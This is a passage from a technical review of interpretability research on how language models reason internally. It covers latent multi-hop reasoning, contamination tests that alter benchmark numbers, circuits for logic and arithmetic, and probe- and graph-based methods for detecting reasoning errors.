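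Latent two-hop reasoning is thus well established in the strongest models of early 2026, and three-hop reasoning is possible but unreliable. Newer models may do better.

### Reading the hidden steps

Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of Gemini or Claude, but Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar filler effects in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On two-hop questions, such as what letter the name of Haryana's capital ends with, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. On chains of equations with random numbers, which a model can't have memorised, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

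Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so it can't lengthen the chain of steps possible in a single pass. When DeepSeek had to add two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer.

When the answer was wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. This helps locate errors, but the sum isn't an independent sign of reasoning. It is the answer, so one would expect to find it shortly before a correct answer however the model reached it. The two retrieved numbers would be the better test of engagement, and they appeared whether the answer was right or wrong.

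To find out whether the model uses these states, Brauer and colleagues ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied what attention heads read at the filler positions in the first question into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates and became the model's answer 13% of the time. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place but became the answer only 6.4% of the time. The filler states clearly influence the answer, but the model can presumably recompute much of the result from the second question, which is still in the prompt.

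In two-number sums with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of the full shift in rank. Copying the other 41 had little effect. Here the model used the readable information, which it did not do with the Texas copy at the end of the Dallas question.

### Changing the numbers in a benchmark question

Most benchmarks were not built to exclude shortcuts, and models may have seen their questions in training. Researchers can test for memorised answers by removing the written reasoning and changing the question. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does both. One question describes a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The altered version has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model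 that can calculate the answer internally should do equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the first answer should fail on the second.

Two mathematics models had to answer immediately. Both had trained on the problem collections GSM8K and MATH. GSM1K is a similar collection published after their training.

| Correct without written reasoning | Original question | Numbers changed |
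|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16% | 18% |

The gaps appear only on the collections the models had seen. Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a confidence score. From the p-value p of the difference, they compute

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1),

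where B is an upper limit on how strongly the data can favour contamination. A p-value of 0.01 gives B ≈ 8 and a confidence of 89%. Above p ≈ 0.37, they set the confidence to 50%, meaning no evidence either way. Because B is an upper limit, the score is the most the data could justify from even odds, and it applies to a whole benchmark instead of a single answer.

Qwen still solved 31% of the altered MATH questions without writing out any steps, so memorisation explains only part of its 49% on the originals. Some of the 31% may come from latent reasoning, though it also includes guesses.

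Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on school mathematics in 11 languages. They cut off the written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. With no written reasoning, the models got about 20% right in English and some other widely used languages. On competition problems, early correct answers largely disappeared. A correct answer after a midway cut is weaker evidence of latent reasoning, because the text that is left may contain intermediate results even if it doesn't contain the answer.

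Liu, Zhao and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered correctly without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed a single number in each. The models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases. This is an upper limit on memorisation, because about 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer. The researchers infer that the models largely recompute their solutions. But a model could drop the old answer without finding the new one, and they report only how often the models repeated the old answer.

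They also take the models' success on reworded questions as evidence against memorisation by surface pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on these questions in English. Lan and colleagues' results weaken this argument. Qwen solved 43% of reworded MATH questions, compared with 31% when the numbers changed as well, so a model can still recall a memorised answer when the question is reworded.

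### What behavioural tests leave open

A correct answer to a well-designed question can still come from a direct association. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues described earlier, trivial examples such as b→b led a model to link a directly to c, although a and c never appeared together in training. Searching the training data for documents that contain both names would not have detected this shortcut. Changing the numbers in a question also cannot show how a model produced a particular answer, because the model may have memorised an answer that it could also have worked out.

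Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. With back-patching, models correctly answered many two-hop questions they had previously got wrong, and the success of Balesni and colleagues' models depended on how they had learned the facts. A model may fail because it made a mistake while reasoning or because it had too few layers to finish.

Questions without shortcuts are not enough to test an indicator, because they provide reasoned answers but no correct shortcut answers to compare them with. Models that have already been trained on the test questions could provide these. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reworded versions of half the questions in a dataset and held back the other half, so they know which answers the models had a chance to memorise. Their method uses only the models' outputs. Measuring circuit engagement on correct answers from both halves would test whether engagement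 can distinguish recall from reasoning.

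## Circuits for logic and arithmetic in pretrained models

Researchers have also looked for circuits in pretrained models using logic and arithmetic problems. These problems are built from arbitrary letters and numbers, so they allow fewer shortcuts than questions about real people and places. Each step applies a rule to something in the prompt, which means a circuit should contain parts that select the relevant information and parts that apply the rule.

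### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, represented the correct solution to a problem as a tree, with the premises at the bottom and later steps above them. Their method, MechanisticProbe, records how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to each statement in each layer. From these numbers, a simple classifier predicts which statements the solution needs. Given the necessary statements, it also predicts how high each one stands in the tree. Both predictions receive a score,

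score = (F1 model − F1 random) / (1 − F1 random),

where F1 measures how well the classifier does and "random" means the same procedure on a model with random weights. A score of zero means that attention reveals no more about the tree than it does in the random model.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on tasks such as finding the third-smallest of 16 numbers. It then had step-order scores of 88–98%, compared with at most 21% before fine-tuning, when it could not do the task. They also gave LLaMA 7B short theorem-proving problems from the ProofWriter collection. With 24 statements in the prompt, the step-order score was 80%, but the score for picking out the necessary statements was only 9%.

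Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems to relate the scores to accuracy. Across the samples, LLaMA's accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the step-order score and at 0.27 with the statement-selection score. The researchers also negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, which should not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the step-order score was below 70%, and rose by around 4% where it was high. Problems with more irrelevant statements tended to have both lower step-order scores and lower accuracy, so difficulty may explain part of these results.

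Attention to the right statements does not show that the answer depends on that attention. Hou and colleagues ran a causal test only on GPT-2's number task. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most on a particular position had little effect. For LLaMA, the evidence is a correlation with correct answers, on problems whose reasoning trees had at most one step above the premises.

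### Four groups of heads for one inference

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) looked for a causal circuit in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. One of their problems gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and states that A is true, B is false and D is true. The task is to find the truth value of C. Given a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true".

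Hong and colleagues studied the point just before the model writes the first token of the proof, A. To choose it, the model has to find the rule about C, check the facts about A and B, and pick the one that is true. If the problem asked about E instead, the proof would have to start with D. They therefore changed only the variable in the question, copied activations between runs on the two versions, and measured how far each attention head shifted the model's preference between A and D.

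In Gemma-2-9B, which wrote correct proofs for about 83% of these problems, they found 13 important heads in four groups. To test whether these heads were sufficient, they let the 13 run normally and fixed every other attention head to its activations from the question about E. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for A. When they fixed the 13 heads too, the figure was −100%, meaning the model preferred D as strongly as it normally prefers A. They then left out one group at a time.

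| Group of heads | What it does | Where a typical head attends | Preference for A without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Finds the rule about C | Over 85% on the C in that rule | −97% |
| Rule-moving | Carries the rule to the end of the prompt | About 50% on the C in the question | −40% |
| Fact-processing | Finds the relevant fact | About 60% on "A is true" | 17% |
| Decision | Selects the answer | About 80% on the A in that fact | −111% |

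Further swaps tested whether each group of heads does what its name implies. Reversing the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged, but the model has to find the rule in a different place. As expected, this swap had its largest effect through the rule-locating heads, and changing which facts were true had its largest effect through the fact-processing heads. These predictions are much more specific than the three rules in the database experiment, which tested only whether a schema word had an effect and where it could be restored.

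This is strong evidence that the model finds the rule first and uses it to find the fact. But the sufficiency test is narrower than the 94% figure makes it seem, because it covers only the part of the computation that differs between a question about C and one about E, and the MLP blocks were free to respond throughout. The circuit also performs only one inference, and Hong and colleagues did not test longer chains.

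Solving the problem does not require the division into four groups either. In Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of through the decision heads, and additional heads respond to the words "and" and "or". Three-layer models trained only on this task were nearly always right, but they mixed the steps together. Searching those models for four separate groups would miss the reasoning in the most accurate ones.

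### A syllogism circuit that works by elimination

A circuit can also produce valid conclusions in a way that does not look much like logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeded, meaning it scored C higher than B, on 67% of these prompts.

B is a likely wrong answer because it already follows "All A are" earlier in the prompt. Some early heads respond to this repetition by promoting B. Other heads detect that B occurs twice in the premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score for B. Applying the logit lens to this head for all 26 letters showed that it suppresses whichever letter it attends to. Later heads, called mover heads, carry information about the letters to the end of the prompt. Some of them promote C and others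 still promote B, but the net effect favours C.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of its heads with averages, one after another, and the difference between the scores for C and B fell steadily. They then replaced the outputs of all the attention heads with averages. Restoring the heads in the circuit brought the difference back to its original level. They did not report how either change affected accuracy. The results were similar when they used numbers instead of letters or wrote "Each A is B".

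They also tested syllogisms about real things. Removing the circuit still reduced the score difference, but restoring it was not enough to recover the difference when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Heads outside the circuit evidently contribute knowledge about the words. In another test, they changed only the subject, such as "pilots", which does not affect whether "blond" or "people" completes the argument. The score difference fell by 0.66 on average with words and by 0.00 with letters, though the effect varied widely between prompts.

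Kim, Valentino and Freitas describe this as content-independent reasoning that is contaminated by beliefs. But the circuit may only be suppressing a repeated term, which is a good rule of thumb in syllogisms because the term that occurs in both premises never appears in the conclusion. The researchers tested only valid forms. An invalid argument such as "All A are B; all C are B; therefore all A are C" would show whether the circuit does more, because B is repeated there too but the conclusion does not follow.

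Those tests included 15 forms of syllogism. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. But it was also necessary and sufficient for "Some A are B. All B are C", which the model usually got wrong, choosing the right term only 43% of the time.

### Decisions in written deductions

The circuits described so far produce one token, while longer deductions usually require a model to write out its steps. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied the choices a model makes while writing these steps. Their problems supply facts and rules that form a graph, and the model must find a path from the facts to the conclusion. At each step it writes the known facts it is using, the rule it is applying and what follows.

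Models were least confident when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that required different choices. To test the choice of premise, for example, they changed one fact. They then patched the attention heads at the position where the model makes the decision.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads, or about 3%, restored nearly all of the difference between the two prompts for choosing premises and rules. For deciding whether to add a premise, patching a similar share of heads restored 60–85% of the difference across the models tested. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and patching the most important of them had less effect, probably because other heads carried the same information. Some heads also responded to the search order in the worked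 examples, such as exploring all nearby facts before going deeper, but this effect was weaker and less consistent.

They then switched off heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The share of correct steps fell from about 65% to nearly zero in Qwen3-8B and from about 50% to nearly zero in Llama. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced it far less. The models often kept writing in the correct format, but the steps no longer followed from the premises, so a correctly formatted deduction is not a sign that these heads are working.

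Some of this damage may have had little to do with deduction. When the models wrote in ordinary prose, switching off the heads reduced their accuracy on ProntoQA, a collection of true-or-false problems, to nearly zero, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the model could no longer use the information in the prompt at all. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that setting heads to zero can disrupt a model in general. Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell, so these heads are not exclusive to deduction.

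### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Because the textbook algorithm for arithmetic is known, researchers can check whether a model uses it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, do not use it. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", contained two numbers and an operator, and each number was a single token.

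In Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations and computed

faithfulness = (N circuit − N none) / (N model − N none),

where N is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and "none" means that they averaged every component. The circuit scored 96%. This is slightly different from getting 96% of the answers right, because the right answer can have a high logit and still come second.

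About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP blocks were enough for a high score. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one was active and found that most follow simple rules, which they call heuristics. One neuron is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Such rules matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator.

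Each rule supports many wrong answers along with the right one, but together the rules can identify the right answer. In a simplified example for 226 − 68, one rule favours results from 150 to 180, and another favours results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule, which favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, narrows these to 158, the correct answer. The real neurons add to the scores of candidates instead of eliminating them, so a few neurons can be wrong without changing the answer.

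To test this explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that did not apply.

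On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems that Llama got wrong than to those it got right, so an indicator that counted active arithmetic neurons would tend to be higher for wrong answers. However, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly higher when the model was correct.

### One addition along two paths

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar combination of partial results when they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum, with features that favour values around 92. Another path works out the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that is active for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table.

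The two results are enough to find the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The textbook method would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model doesn't need to carry the 1, because the estimate supplies the tens digit.

The estimate can also be rough. If the model chose the closest number with the right last digit, any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95. An estimate of 88 would give 85, so some of the model's mistakes would probably be off by exactly ten. Forgetting to carry in the textbook method can produce the same mistake, so one could not tell from the final answer alone which method the model had used.

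### Whether a collection of rules can reason

Llama's arithmetic circuit is active, and the model's answers causally depend on it. Whether the model reaches those answers by reasoning depends on what counts as an intermediate step.

One argument that the model's answers to addition problems are reasoned is that it is not recalling stored answers. There are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, far more than the 3,200 neurons mainly responsible for its answers. The model must therefore be using rules that apply to many problems, including ones it has never seen. People who add on paper also rely on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, and we still consider that calculating.

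Claude's addition also seems to fit the definition used here, because the model uses two intermediate results, the estimate and the last digit. In the arithmetic version of replacing France with Italy, an experimenter would replace "ends in 5" with "ends in 4" and leave the estimate alone. The answer should then change to 94.

The argument against calling this multi-step reasoning is that most of the rules in Llama work in parallel. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 does not depend on the output of the neuron that promotes even numbers, and both add directly to the final scores. This is more like adding up separate contributions than following a sequence of steps. Removing one rule usually makes the right answer less likely without producing a particular different answer, because the other rules still raise the right answer's score. Some neurons respond to only one of the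 two operands and pass information to later layers, so the process is not entirely parallel.

Another objection is that Llama's method is unreliable. The textbook method works for numbers of any length, while a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for larger ones. Llama makes mistakes even on numbers it can represent as single tokens. It would not meet Linzen's standard of applying an algorithm reliably, and Nwadike and colleagues would probably classify its method as learned association. The models that added and subtracted numbers in the order they appeared also solved many new problems, but their method failed when a variable was subtracted.

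Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. That seems right, and it means that a choice between reasoning and recall is too simple for arithmetic. Engagement of this circuit is good evidence that a model calculated its answer from the numbers in the prompt, but much weaker evidence that it did so in steps.

The evidence for multi-step reasoning is stronger for Claude, but the two models may differ less than these descriptions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues classified individual neurons, while Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into paths. The many narrow rules about size in Llama could together produce a single estimate. An experimenter could test whether Llama's neurons work together by simultaneously changing all those that carry information about the last digit, then checking whether the model outputs the new digit or only assigns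 less probability to the old one.

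## Predicting wrong answers from internal activity

Llama's arithmetic circuit is active whether the model gets a sum right or wrong, so its activity alone doesn't show which answers are right. Researchers have therefore compared models' internal activity on right and wrong answers to find differences that predict errors. This usually requires only an answer key, so it is much easier to scale up than tracing circuits by hand.

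### Heads that represent the task

A model may fail because it doesn't identify the task it has been given. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, investigated why accuracy depends so heavily on wording. They used 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On opposites, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts for the same task.

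They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found that some heads' top words describe the task instead of the answer. For "The capital city of Japan is", one of these "lexical task heads" gives "cities" and "towns", while other heads, called "retrieval heads", give the answer, "Tokyo".

Some prompts described the task and others showed examples of it, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output also rose with accuracy as the researchers added examples to the prompt.

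To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some answers, and more of the retrieval heads then favoured the right answer. With prompts that gave no task, such as "Japan:", the same kind of patch recovered 10–90% of performance, depending on the task. On two-hop tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, patching the heads for both "country" and "capital" recovered 12–50%.

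Lexical task heads represent the task but don't carry out its steps. On the Eiffel Tower question, a "capital" head could be active whether the model first identified France or went straight to Paris. Heads for the wrong task can also be strongly active. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", apparently because North Korea could be the missile's producer or its country. Ambiguous prompts like this one activated the heads for naming a country more strongly and the heads for naming a producer less. A detector based on these heads would therefore need information about which task the user meant.

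### Heads that favour wrong answers

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in long written solutions to seven tasks. Each task could be lengthened without changing its rules, for example by multiplying longer numbers or keeping track of up to 50 actions. The mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of step. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors by Qwen2.5-7B came from recalling the wrong name. Because the mistakes were concentrated in this way, the researchers could compare right and wrong predictions at the same kind of token.

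They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model's original prediction became. Ten heads in early layers were necessary for both right and wrong predictions. The other heads that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones. When the model was wrong, switching off any one of four heads that supported the error raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The corrected predictions relied on nearly the same heads as ordinary right predictions, with 14 of the top 15 in common.

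In these cases, the model evidently had a working route to the right answer, but a competing one overrode it. The competing heads may not carry out faulty reasoning themselves. Three of the four are in the first layer, where no head can use a result computed earlier in the same forward pass, so they probably supply information that causes errors in later layers.

The heads that write the answer near the end of the network are less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Six of the ten most influential heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. When Li and colleagues decoded two of these heads on wrong predictions, the right token ranked close behind the wrong one.

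They also built an automatic correction method. When the model is uncertain about the next token, a small second model selects which attention heads to switch off. For comparison, they ran a version that was given the exact location of each error.

| Average accuracy on seven tasks | Unchanged | Automatic correction | Error locations supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
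| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Much of the possible gain depends on finding the errors, and the automatic version finds them using the output's uncertainty rather than the heads' activity. The experiment therefore shows that these heads contribute to errors, without showing that their activity would reveal them. Removing a competing route also helps only if the model has another route that works. Llama 3 8B scored 0% on long multiplication in all three conditions.

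### Neurons that differ between right and wrong solutions

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, looked at individual MLP neurons. They sampled several solutions to each problem, paired right ones with wrong ones, and scored each neuron by

S = average activity in right solutions − average activity in wrong solutions.

They kept only neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, then chose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total. They call these "reasoning-critical neurons", although the method selects them for their relation to correctness.

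A preliminary study trained probes to predict whether a solution was right from neuron activity at the end of it. On competition mathematics, the AUROC was 67–76%. Each problem contributed four right and four wrong solutions, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising hard problems. However, the study used only 28 problems, and solutions to the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe might have recognised a particular wrong answer instead of a sign of bad reasoning. The solutions also came from a 32-billion-parameter model, while the probes used the activations of much smaller models processing that text, so the result concerns how a model responds to another model's solution rather than how it works through its own.

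Another predictor reached an AUROC of 83% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It probably detected how difficult each problem was for the model, since it used only the model's activity on the question, before the model had written any steps that could contain mistakes.

When this predictor indicated a likely failure, Dong and colleagues steered the model by adding a fixed amount to the selected neurons' activity. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. The test sets had only 23 and 22 problems, so each gain was three problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain averaged over four runs with random sampling was only about one point. On larger test sets, the smaller model gained 1.6 points on 500 MATH problems and 0.8 points on 1,319 GSM8K problems. Steering random neurons instead reduced the number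 of problems solved by three on each AIME set. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters, but the AIME sets are too small to establish how much.

### A correctness signal that makes the model write steps

The gains from *COMPASS*, a steering method that Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, introduced, are much larger. They asked models to answer mathematics questions directly, without an explanation, and recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the prompt. For each head, they computed a correctness direction,

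θ = (μ right − μ wrong) / ‖μ right − μ wrong‖,

where μ right and μ wrong are the head's average outputs on questions that the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. Correct and incorrect answers also tended to begin with different words. They therefore chose eight heads in the last layers for which a push along θ most favoured the words that usually begin a correct answer.

Steering these heads raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% in Qwen3-4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% in Gemma 4 12B. In a test on Llama, a single head accounted for 10 of the 18.7 points gained, and reversing the steering direction reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%. Steering random heads from the same layers barely changed accuracy on a harder set of problems, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction slightly reduced it.

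The heads clearly affect the answers, and they do so by helping to start extra reasoning in the text the model writes. In one problem, half of Mary's 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk each and the other half give 2 kg each. Llama's direct answer was 15 kg. After steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out 15 kg and 30 kg in writing, and added them.

The correctness direction may therefore mainly reflect whether the model is about to write out its working or state an answer. Making every answer start with "To", without changing the heads, would show how much of the gain comes from the opening word.

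Dutta and colleagues also tried an earlier method that steers the heads from which a probe best predicts correctness. On the harder problems, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 42.4% to 23.6%. The heads that best predict correctness are therefore not necessarily the ones that produce correct answers.

### Circuit-based reasoning verification

A solution can contain many correct steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong, but labels based on the answer key cover only the final result. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly teach a detector where a solution failed or what kind of failure it was. They also don't distinguish a problem the model couldn't solve from a near miss, where it could have recovered at every point tested.

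In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) labelled individual steps. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, uses the model's internal computation to predict whether a written step is wrong. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out solutions to arithmetic expressions, GSM8K word problems and Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not".

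The researchers kept labels for the Boolean and arithmetic steps only when an automatic check and a larger language model agreed. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model. In a sample of Boolean and arithmetic steps, people agreed with the larger model 84% of the time and with each other 87% of the time. Most disagreements came after a first mistake, where a calculation can be correct but use a wrong number, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step.

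They first replaced the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, each with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active at once. They then built an attribution graph for every written step, tracing the influences on the model's prediction at the step's last token. After pruning the graph to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence, they described it with three families of measurements:

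| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole graph | Number of active features, confidence in the next token |
| Nodes | Strength and influence of the features, number of features in each layer |
| Connections | Density of the graph, length of the paths from prompt to output |

A gradient-boosted classifier uses these measurements to score how likely the step is to be wrong. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The classifier receives no information about what the features represent, so it can't distinguish a Belgium feature from a France feature. If the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Belgium, the classifier could detect the error only if the strength or arrangement of the features was unusual.

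### High scores and rare errors

The method predicted errors better than every alternative Zhao and colleagues tried. The best alternative on each task used only the model's output scores. The last row of this table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| AUROC of the best alternative | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
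| Steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Correct steps flagged when the method catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| Flagged steps that are actually wrong | 0.24% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

The method has an AUROC of 75.9% on the Boolean task, but errors there are very rare, at about 200 in 100,000 steps. To catch 190 of them, the method also flags about 79,000 of the 99,800 correct steps (79%). A flagged step is therefore only slightly more likely to be wrong than an average step, at one in 417 compared with one in 500.

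The method does better if users can accept catching fewer than 95% of errors. On arithmetic, an average of about 29% of flagged steps are wrong across the range of thresholds, compared with 1.2% for random flags. On Boolean logic, the average is still only about 1%, and the Boolean figures are uncertain because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

The advantage over simpler internal methods may be smaller than it appears. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on the model's average internal state during a step, and these reached only 53–56%. On two of the three tasks, the probes did best at layer 0, which represents the tokens before the model has processed them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 95.5% for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B, tested on 100 examples. The two results come from different models and data, so they don't show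 which method is better, but they suggest that probes can perform better than the ones Zhao and colleagues trained.

Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool. Building a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than running a probe, so the method is impractical for routine checking.

### Difficult steps and badly executed steps

The method is supposed to detect signs that the model executed a step badly. To find out when those signs appear, Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being checked.

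| AUROC | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 68.7% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Word problems | 70.3% | 70.2% |

On word problems, errors could be predicted as well before the model wrote the step as after. On the other tasks, waiting improved prediction, but most of the signal was present before the step was written. The early graphs may reflect the difficulty of the coming step, much as the AIME predictor probably picked up on the difficulty of problems. They could also reflect a bad plan the model has already formed.

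Even the improvement after the step may not come from its execution. The later graph shows how the model predicts the token after the step's result. It can include the calculation through attention, but it may also capture how the model responds to a wrong equation already in its own text. A more direct test would build the graph where the model produces the result, such as just after the equals sign.

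Problem length doesn't explain the method's success, since the method kept its advantage on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators. However, steps within one expression can differ in difficulty.

The researchers also removed one family of measurements at a time. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 92.5% to 88.3% without the node measurements, to 89.6% without the whole-graph measurements, and to 90.9% without the connection measurements. The arrangement of the connections, which is closest to the idea of a circuit, therefore added the least, while the strength and location of the active features mattered more.

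When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell within the much wider range of the correct ones. Some correct steps lay in a region with no wrong steps, and they call this region a zone of computational integrity. The graphs may therefore be more useful for finding steps that are very likely correct than for finding mistakes. A user could accept the steps in that region and check the rest, if the region also had no wrong steps on new problems.

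### Each task has its own signs of error

If bad reasoning had a general internal signature, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. For the most part, it didn't.

| AUROC by training data | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

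The classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57.0% on word problems, although those also require arithmetic. In two cases, the transferred classifier did worse than guessing, so patterns associated with errors on one task were slightly more common in correct steps on the other.

Training one classifier on all three tasks restored most of the performance, although its Boolean score was still more than ten points below the specialised classifier's. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each. Those examples would be missing for an unfamiliar type of question, where a warning would be most useful.

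Probes also transfer poorly between subjects. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probes trained on mathematics reached 54–55% on science questions that call for common sense, compared with 63–69% for probes trained on those questions.

### Repairing a wrong step

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct a mistake in the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, wrote 7 × 14 = 98, and finished with 105. The classifier flagged the second step. In the graph for that step, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

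This shows that the feature contributed to this mistake, but it doesn't show that the classifier's measurements cause errors in general, because the researchers chose the feature for its meaning, which the classifier doesn't use. The repair was also fairly easy because only an addition and a multiplication remained in the expression, so discouraging multiplication left addition as the obvious choice. The feature is in the last layer, so suppressing it may have changed which operation the model wrote next without changing how it interpreted the brackets.

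In a second example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then treated the minus sign as "−1 − 41" and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to write −1 × 41 = −41. The first example needed less multiplication instead, so the activity of such a feature can't indicate an error by itself, because the right level depends on the step.

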